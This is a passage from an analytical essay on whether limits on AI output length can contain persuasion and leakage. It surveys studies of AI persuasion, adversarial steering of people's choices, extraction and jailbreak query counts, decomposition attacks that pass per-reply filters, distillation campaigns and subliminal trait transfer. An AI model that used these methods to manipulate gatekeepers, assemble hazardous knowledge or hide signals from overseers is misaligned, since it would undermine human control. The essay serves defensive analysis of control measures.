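The experiments below measure either a small shift in a group's average opinion, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100, or a changed decision at a moment the researchers choose, such as whether to sign a petition. The debate over output limits is mostly about control of a particular person, such as the gatekeeper in an AI-box game, and none of these experiments measures that.

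### Conversations and single messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement before and after talking with a model that argued for a set position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a persuasive text of about 200 words. Conversation was more persuasive than the text by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5.

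Those percentages imply that the static message moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with a little over 10 for the conversation. Someone who could send only 200 words would still get about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

Conversations can also move voters. In election experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her, and effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Another 2025 experiment tested 720 static messages by 24 models on almost 26,000 people. At this length, the largest models wrote only slightly more persuasive messages than models a tenth of their size.

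In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on immigration or on political topics in schools. It sent one generic message, sent one tailored to the participant's background and politics, argued for six turns, or held a six-turn "motivational interview", which tries to draw the arguments out of the participant. Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor six turns of argument clearly beat the generic message, and the interview often did worse.

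The two results conflict less than they seem to. If a message shifts opinion by 2.5 to 4 points and a conversation shifts it 41% more, the difference is only 1 to 1.6 points. Argyle's experiments would probably have missed this, because the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 1.5 to 2 points.

The conversations also differed. Argyle's team had a model summarise the core argument of each text, and the summaries from all four conditions overlapped heavily. No treatment took longer than a few minutes. Hackenburg's participants talked for longer, often with models instructed to supply as many facts as possible. A conversation that only repeats the argument of a single message should persuade people about as well as the message does.

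*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), a smaller study, also found no difference between a conversation and a single paragraph. It asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 bot, or read one paragraph about each question written by a person or the bot. They changed 48 of 250 answers (19.2%) after talking with the bot and 46 of 250 (18.4%) after reading its paragraphs. But no group answered twice without a conversation or paragraph in between, so some of the changes may come from people wavering on hard questions. Some participants changed an answer even after reading a paragraph by the bot that agreed with them.

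Research on conspiracy theories provides better evidence that one message can replace a conversation. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-5.2 then argued with them in a conversation, wrote them a single message about their reasons, or chatted with them about something unrelated. The single message substantially reduced belief in the theory. GPT-5.2 had an advantage over the writer of a generic message, because participants had already typed out the reasons that it would otherwise have needed a conversation to learn.

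A short advertisement can change people's minds about as much as a conversation with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, with 5,267 participants. The chatbot typically wrote 281 words over five turns, and the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds. Both raised the share of people who supported the policy by about the same amount, and the advertisements did slightly better when support was measured on a five-point scale. At 150 words a minute, such an advertisement has room for 75 to 150 spoken words, though its pictures and voices carry far more data than a text of that length.

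### What cutting the words does

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) shortened the AI's side of a conversation. They first had AI models compete with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, at changing people's views on British policy. The models won by 4.6 points. Their replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

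The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, matching that of the debaters after eight hours of coaching, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. The number of turns barely changed, so the AI wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900. It kept about 70% of its effect.

The replies were slower as well as shorter, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length. A reader who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest or think of more objections. The 4.2 points could therefore overstate the effect of shortening the replies.

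Hackenburg's team attributes most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made. The limits cut that number from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted it better than the number of words did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up.

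On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so the first few claims account for most of the effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. The coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation, judging by how much coaching raised the number, and were as persuasive as the AI with 12. A handful of claims in under 300 words can evidently be quite persuasive.

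How much more a sender could shorten a message depends on why claims persuade. The researchers offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little persuasion, in which case a short message has to be weak. The number of claims may itself impress people, which also requires a longer message. Or most claims may not persuade a given reader, and a longer list is more likely to include the one that does. In that case, a sender who knew which claim would work could leave out the others.

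Costello and colleagues came closer to varying only length. In their first experiment, they told GPT-4 to keep its replies to 137 conspiracy believers "as short as possible while still being persuasive". This roughly halved the length without clearly reducing the effect on belief. But they had chosen the group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of a quarter. The only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the model to persuade people without facts or arguments.

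Nobody appears to have published measurements of how persuasion varies across the full range of message lengths for human readers. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) used language models as the readers and varied the maximum number of tokens in each persuasive text. Longer texts persuaded more, especially on questions with a correct answer, but the gains shrank as the texts grew. Models can be poor stand-ins for people, so this result is weak evidence of how short a message can be and still persuade a person.

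### How much better choice of words adds

Limiting a message's length protects readers less if the sender can compensate by choosing better words. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

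Picking the best of 12 candidate replies at each turn applies about 3.6 bits of selection, or about 25 bits over a seven-turn conversation. This made two open models more persuasive by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

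These gains are modest, but a better way of choosing among the same 12 replies might produce much larger ones, because the reward model could only estimate what would persuade someone. The replies also contained slightly more factual claims (1.15 more per conversation for the open models), so part of the gain may come from extra information.

Personalizing the messages helped even less. Hackenburg's team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle's study found no measurable gain from tailoring messages.

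This is evidence against the idea that a good profile makes a short message powerful, at least for political opinions. If information about the reader were that valuable, even a basic profile should have made a clear difference. But none of these models had intimate information about the participants, and they could write long replies. A profile might help more when the sender has room for only one claim and has to choose which.

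### How long it lasts and what it costs

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In Chen's first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot kept 57% of its effect after five weeks, and a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students kept 56%. In the debater study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

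It isn't clear that the effects of short messages fade faster than those of long ones. The AI wrote several times as much as the human persuaders and kept 14% of its effect, compared with their 5%, but both figures are very uncertain. A sender who needs to influence only one decision doesn't need the effect to last.

Outside an experiment, someone also has to get people to read the message. Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation had the same lasting effect as in the survey, 5 percentage points, this comes to $74 per person persuaded. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company lowered it to $48.

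The researchers estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per person, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But this comparison depends on assuming that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect and the advertisement only 1%, the lowest figure from any of the 12 experts they asked. The median expert said 14%, which would lower the cost of an advertisement to about $7 per person at the same price of $50 per thousand viewings.

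The chatbot was also hard to scale up. When the researchers offered payment, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote more than one message to the chatbot. A short message has a large advantage here because people may read it before deciding whether to listen. A cap on length prevents conversations that few people would have agreed to, but still allows the kind of message that reaches everyone.

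### Decisions at a chosen moment

A person's opinion can shift on a 100-point scale without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly. They had models talk with 14,779 British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

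In the debater study, participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had run campaigns for the charity increased it by less than 7 pence.

The messages that change opinions most may not be the ones that change actions most. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first petition experiment, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the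 strategies increased it by 23.7.

If a message needs facts to change an opinion, a tight length limit should weaken it by leaving less room for them. An appeal to act may need much less space, especially since the effect on signing was largest among people who already supported the cause and so didn't need to be persuaded of it. But every strategy was used over a whole conversation, and nobody tested whether one sentence would have been enough.

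The size of these effects also shows that the earlier bounds give people little protection from mild manipulation. Those bounds depend on p, the share of readers on whom the most effective single sentence would work. Suppose one sentence had a tenth of the smaller effect on petitions, changing what 1.28% of readers do. An AI that learned 7 bits about its reader could then choose among 128 sentences, and 128 × 1.28% is more than 100%, so the bound would guarantee nothing. p can be as low as one in a million only for decisions that almost nobody would make because of a single sentence.

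### One answer, a few words, one verb

Most evidence on shorter messages comes from different kinds of experiment. Robert Epstein and colleagues (2022) gave Americans brief descriptions of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, then let them question a simulated voice assistant. A single answer that favoured one candidate increased the number of people who said they would vote for that candidate by more than 40%. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 50 people in 100 to 70 would count as 40%. The researchers chose people who knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no stake in the election, so one answer made up much of what they knew.

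Writing suggestions are shorter still. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI assistant that suggested ways to continue the text, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts moved towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Each suggestion was short, but a writer could see many of them. Someone who accepts a suggestion also makes the argument in their own name, which may persuade them more than reading it would.

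In the best-known experiment on single words, from 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, describing the crash with the verb "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour with "smashed" and 31.8 with "contacted". In a second experiment, with 150 students, the film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of those who had heard "smashed" remembered seeing some, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit".

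The samples were small, with nine students per verb in the first experiment and 50 per group in the second. If the verb made no difference, a gap as large as 32% against 14% would still arise about 3% of the time. Students who weren't sure of the speed may also reasonably have taken the verb as a hint from someone who knew, which could explain their estimates. The study is better evidence that one word can change an answer than that it can change a firmly held belief.

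### One smiley face at a time

The shortest messages are single faces on a screen. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people chose repeatedly between a left and a right square. After each choice, a smiley face meant they had earned one cent and a sad face meant they had earned nothing. The researchers had secretly made one square the target, and a program they called the adversary was designed to get people to choose it as often as possible.

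This would be easy if the adversary could reward only the target square, so it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Before each choice, it committed to whether each square would give a reward. Someone who chose at random would, on average, get equal rewards from the two squares.

Training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network learned from 484 people who had played without an adversary, and predicted each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The adversary then trained against this network for at least 100,000 steps, earning a point whenever the network chose the target. When real people played, the network tracked their choices, and the adversary used the network's current state to decide where to put the next rewards.

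The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the imitation, so real people were only slightly harder to steer.

Simulated games show how the adversary did it. In one game, it first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw them. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which kept the player interested and saved rewards for later. When the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary put the other square's rewards on the turns when the player was likely to return.

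Each face gives the player one bit, so a simulated game of 100 choices conveys at most 100 bits. The adversary's strength came from its model of the player. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm would have got simulated humans to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the version trained against humans did similarly badly against the algorithm, at 55.2%. These results fit the one-sentence view better than the political experiments do, since a few bits had much more effect when the sender could predict the receiver.

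A second experiment tested an adversary that couldn't see what the player did. Each player saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common shape and hold back for the rare one. The adversary decided when the rare shapes would appear. The 139 players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a small effect, but the adversary couldn't change the shapes or how many of each there were.

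The third experiment was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose whether to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner who repaid at random. Some of this came from keeping more of the money, but another adversary, trained to make both sides earn the same, also produced more equal earnings than the random partner did.

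Ten choices among five repayments convey at most 23 bits, less than the 27 bits Christiano felt fairly safe about. But he was thinking of a message that turns a careful reader into a saboteur, and these players risked only a few cents. The adversary also paid them, and it is sensible to choose options that have been rewarded before. An AI that can only send text cannot reward its readers unless they value something it says.

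The next table puts the experiments on a common scale, using one bit per character for text. The effects themselves are not comparable.

| What the person received | Source | Approximate capacity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with long AI replies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 10,500 bits | 13.9 points |
| Conversation with 55-word AI replies | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 1,900 bits | 9.7 points |
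| One 200-word message | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1,100 bits | 7 points |
| 100 smiley or sad faces | Dezfouli and colleagues | at most 100 bits | target chosen 70% of the time instead of 50% |
| One of five verbs | Loftus and Palmer | 2.3 bits | up to 8.7 miles per hour |

The evidence on written persuasion has a large gap for messages between 100 and 1,100 bits. These lengths run from a short sentence to a long paragraph, the range that matters most for a limit on what an AI may write.

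### Steering a particular person

A sender can't predict from an average effect how one reader will respond. In the debater study, 48% of people who began by opposing the AI's position supported it after the conversation, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders, depending on the group. That is a very high rate for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but a sender who needs one specific person to change sides would still fail about half the time, on questions where people lose nothing by changing sides.

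People differ in how easily they change their minds. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, once a week for four weeks. Most people's conviction in their first position stayed fairly stable. Those who reported changing their minds more tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and outgoing, and to enjoy thinking hard.

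Carrillo's team found that people's background, personality and behaviour in the conversation could predict about a third of the variation in how much they said they had changed their minds. A sender with many possible targets could use this to pick people who are easier to persuade. It helps much less against a gatekeeper someone else has chosen, and the operators could use the same traits to choose one who is hard to persuade. The study relied on people's own reports of change and encouraged them to look for mistakes in what the model wrote, so a model trying to manipulate them might have done better.

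### An experiment to find the minimum

To estimate the minimum length of a persuasive message, researchers would have to vary only the length. The same model could write messages of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words for the same petition. Each participant would read one message and immediately decide whether to sign, without any conversation. A control group would read something neutral.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because short messages probably have small effects. If a fifth of people sign anyway, detecting a rise of 2 percentage points takes about 6,500 people per group, or 45,000 in total, which is fewer than took part in the largest study so far.

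The first result would show only how well a model writes at each length without much searching. As with jailbreaks, the researchers would then have to search harder. They could have the model write 1,000 ten-word messages, test them on one set of people, and send the best to a new set. The new set is needed because the highest score among 1,000 messages will be partly due to luck. The researchers would then repeat this with ten times as many messages. If the effect stayed near zero, that would point to a limit in the readers only if the tests were precise enough to detect a good message.

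With their consent, half of the participants should get messages from a model that has a lot of information about them. The political studies suggest that this information would do little to make a 200-word message more persuasive. On the one-sentence view, it would matter more as the messages got shorter, but no experiment has tested this.

Testing whether a message can control a particular person requires a different study design. Researchers would have to name the person and the decision in advance, allow the sender only one message, and count how often it worked across many people and decisions chosen this way. They would also need similar people who got no message for comparison, since they can't observe what the same person would have done without it.

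## Whether many short outputs add up to a long one

A cap on the length of each message limits harm only if nobody can combine the messages. N replies of k bits each can carry up to Nk bits, so 110 yes-or-no answers can hold as much information as a 20-word English sentence.

The earlier arithmetic for capped lists shows how quickly the protection disappears as replies accumulate. Suppose the harmful fraction is 2^−r, both for single messages and for sequences of messages. N replies of k bits each allow 2^(Nk) sequences, so the expected number of harmful ones is 2^(Nk−r). If r is 40 and each reply carries 10 bits, the expected number is about one billionth for one reply, 1 for four replies, and about a thousand for five.

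Nk is only an upper limit. Ten identical answers to the same question convey no more than one answer, and a reader who has forgotten the early replies can't combine them with later ones. Somebody also has to choose pieces that fit together. The sender can do this, like the two oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message, or the receiver can do it by asking the right questions. If the receiver does it, the model needs no plan and no memory of its earlier answers.

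### Bits leaked per query

A reply can hold hundreds of bits and still tell an attacker almost nothing about the one thing they want to know. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, count only the useful part. Z is everything the attacker sees in response to one query, and T is the property they are after, such as the text of a model's hidden instructions. The leakage per query is the mutual information I(Z;T), or how many bits Z reveals about T. According to their main theorem, an attacker who wants to be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time needs at least

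log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries.

The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three from the OLMo 2 family and two from Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak the model, or recover articles they had trained the model to forget. Some attacks used GCG or PAIR, which adapt each query to the previous replies. Others only paraphrased a fixed set of requests. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. A small language model estimated the leakage from the replies.

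An attacker who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. One who also saw the probability of each token needed about a hundred, and one who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. When Kaneko and Baldwin plotted queries against leakage on logarithmic scales, the adaptive attacks gave slopes between −1.03 and −0.97 on all seven models. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The paraphrasing attacks gave slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, presumably because they didn't use what the replies revealed. Making the models' replies less random reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries, but the slope stayed close to −1.

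### Why the stated minimum is wrong

The inverse relationship is a useful finding, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose T is a yes-or-no fact, both answers are equally likely, and the model's reply always gives the correct answer. The reply leaks one bit, and one query is enough for any ε, yet at ε = 0.01 the formula requires 6.6 queries.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. In the form that *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) gives, someone who guesses a yes-or-no fact wrongly at most a fraction ε of the time can have at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty left, where

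h(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε).

An attacker who starts with one bit of uncertainty must therefore learn at least 1 − h(ε) bits, which takes at least (1 − h(ε))/I queries. This minimum is 0.92/I at ε = 0.01 and never exceeds 1/I. Kaneko and Baldwin instead argue that the attacker must learn at least log2(1/ε) bits because h(ε) is less than log2(1/ε). This doesn't follow, because an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty is not a lower bound on what the attacker must learn.

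Their formula also overestimates how many queries are needed when the replies are unreliable. The table shows how many queries an attacker needs for an error rate of at most 1% if each reply is independently correct with the given probability and the attacker accepts the majority answer.

| Each reply is correct | Leakage per reply | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Replies that are enough | Minimum from Kaneko and Baldwin's formula |
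|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 60% of the time | 0.029 bits | 32 | about 130 | 229 |

A term in log(1/ε) does belong in the answer when replies are noisy, since the attacker has to keep asking to become more certain. *Extrinsic Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2013) quotes the classic result, by Marat Burnashev, for sending one of M messages over a noisy channel with feedback. For small ε, the expected number of uses is approximately

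log M / C + log(1/ε) / C₁.

C is the channel's capacity, and C₁ measures how well one use of the channel distinguishes the two inputs that are easiest to tell apart. Burnashev divides log(1/ε) by C₁, not by the mutual information. In the 90% case, C₁ is about 2.5 bits, nearly five times the leakage. As replies approach perfect reliability, C₁ grows without limit, and the number of additional uses needed for extra certainty falls to zero.

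The experiments don't show that the formula is correct. Fano's inequality also puts I in the denominator, so it predicts the same slope of −1. No adaptive attack used fewer queries than the formula's minimum, but real attacks are rarely optimal, so they would usually use more queries than the true minimum too. The theory is also about learning a fact, whereas a jailbreaker wants to make the model do something. An attacker who knows for certain that a model will refuse has an error rate of zero but hasn't obtained an answer from it.

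For large secrets, the formula instead underestimates the number of queries needed. If T is equally likely to be any of K strings, Fano's inequality requires at least ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1)/I queries. Hidden instructions with 1,100 bits of information, about 200 words of English, would take at least 1,088 queries at one bit each and ε = 0.01. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this bound, but then replace it with log2(1/ε)/I, which gives only 7. In the correct bound, as in the simple Nk calculation, the number of replies an attacker needs grows with the size of the secret. A limit of 100 one-bit replies would keep most of those instructions hidden but would not protect a yes-or-no secret.

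### Harmful knowledge from harmless answers

An attacker can also avoid asking for anything the model would refuse. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) had a small language model break a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones, ask a larger model those questions, and work out the answer to the original from the replies. The small model wrote three questions, read the answers, then wrote three more.

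The larger model was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters checking both its inputs and its replies. The experiment used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful for making weapons. One of the filters flagged all of these questions as unsafe when they were asked directly.

The researchers measured how much the replies increased the small model's confidence in the right option. If its confidence was p₀ before the attack and p₁ after it, the leakage is

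p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The factor p₁ in front stops trivial gains from counting as large ones. Raising the attacker's confidence from 0.1% to 0.9% multiplies it by nine, as does raising it from 10% to 90%, but the first gain leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before, and the formula gives it a score a hundred times lower.

| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage from harmless questions | Leakage from PAIR jailbreaks |
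|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

On a four-option question that starts as a pure guess, a leakage of 0.95 raises confidence in the right option to 67% to 81%, depending on the base of the logarithm. A leakage of 0.43 raises it to 47% to 55%. The harmless questions did better in every row, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. They also set off the filters less often, averaging at most 0.34 times per attack, compared with up to 2.07 for PAIR.

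The experiment shows that checking each reply separately can fail even when every check gives the right verdict, because no single reply was the problem. It doesn't show how few bits would have been enough, because the replies had no length limit and picking the right option on a test is much easier than building a weapon.

### A budget for leakage and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the expected leakage about a dangerous question to ε per reply. Their theorem bounds the leakage from k replies by kε plus a term for dependence between the replies, which is zero if the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One reply is a random digit, and another is the last digit of the sum of that random digit and the secret. Each reply alone is equally likely to be any digit, whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing, but together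 the two replies reveal the secret. Adding up capacity is safer than adding up leakage, because k replies of b bits can never carry more than kb bits in total.

One defence gives the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message. To keep the expected leakage per question to ε or less, t can be at most ε divided by the leakage of the worst possible reply. If operators allow a total leakage of 0.5 over 100 independent questions, each may leak 0.005. If the worst reply leaks 1, the system can then answer only one question in 200 on average.

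The system's usefulness to honest users also falls to the same fraction t of what it was. Operators could apply the rule only to risky subjects, but they would have to recognise those subjects in questions that an attacker has designed to look innocent. They would also need to know the worst-case leakage over every question and every attacker's prior knowledge, which nobody can compute for a real model. Glukhov's team proves that any defence of this kind similarly reduces the system's usefulness to people whose questions overlap with the dangerous ones, such as a doctor who may need the same fact about a toxin as a poisoner.

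The researchers compare this to the history of data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from a dataset and assume that nobody could identify the people in it, until others identified them by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy replaced that assumption with a mathematical limit on how much each release of data can reveal about one person.

### Copying abilities through answers

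Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. It transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without requiring its weights, and each output used is an ordinary reply to a customer.

A few thousand answers can be useful training data. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 20 megabytes. Uploading that much would take about three minutes even under the strict limit of 10 GB a day in the earlier example.

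Companies have reported much larger efforts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Lawfare mentions a separate Google report of an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

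At 1,000 tokens per reply, 16 million replies would total about 32 GB, or 3% of the size of a 1 TB model. An output limit designed to stop weight theft would therefore do little to stop distillation. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broader accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's dates conflict, however. The agencies list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January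 2025.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

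Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. People disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't remove the need for computing power or reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, so the combined outputs yield less than the original model.

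### Traits that pass through number sequences

In distillation, the useful content is visible in the answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. This effect is also how the lists of numbers made a model answer in German.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The training data doesn't include the instruction about the animal, but the copy may start naming that animal as its favourite. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in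 a small Qwen model for some animals.

This is a very inefficient way to send a message. If each reply contained ten numbers, 10,000 replies could carry about a million bits, whereas naming one animal out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. But no single reply contains anything that a filter checking them one at a time could detect.

Cloud and colleagues didn't observe the effect when the two models had different origins, so a company's model probably wouldn't pick up hidden traits from training on a competitor's answers. Companies that train new models on the outputs of their own older ones, which Anthropic says is routine, have more reason for concern.

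The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer. The team saw no effect in Llama 3.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models.

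Traits that transferred usually appeared only in a familiar context. Qwen normally receives a standing instruction that gives its name. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a model that favored wolves, a copy of Qwen with this instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies, up from 8.9%. The rate was 19.9% when the instruction gave ChatGPT's name and maker instead, and 12.9% with no instruction. When the researchers trained with the ChatGPT version at rank 8, the rate was 97.9% with that instruction and 0.9% with Qwen's own. Turning off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

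If a sender and receiver have agreed on a code, the sender can also hide a message in ordinary text, a few bits at a time, by choosing between wordings that read equally well.

### What a limit has to count

To limit what someone can assemble, operators have to cap the total output per reader, task and period across all copies of the model, counting everyone who can pool their replies as one reader. A cap per account would not stop the proxy network that Anthropic found, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones from other customers. When one account reached its cap, the network could switch to another.

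Copies of a model also have to share one budget, because ten copies that may each send 10 bits can together give one reader 100 bits, the point at which Christiano would distrust a channel. The copies don't have to coordinate if the reader combines their outputs. An attacker can also send different parts of a question to different companies' models, so that each company sees only a harmless fragment. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records to find campaigns spread across several of them.

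The period an output limit should cover depends on whether the effect of earlier outputs fades. A cap of 10 bits a day still lets 100 bits through in ten days. If the danger is persuasion, which mostly wears off within months, operators could reasonably let the budget recover over time. If the danger is a leaked secret, someone can save the replies and combine them later, so the limit has to cover the total for as long as the secret is worth protecting.

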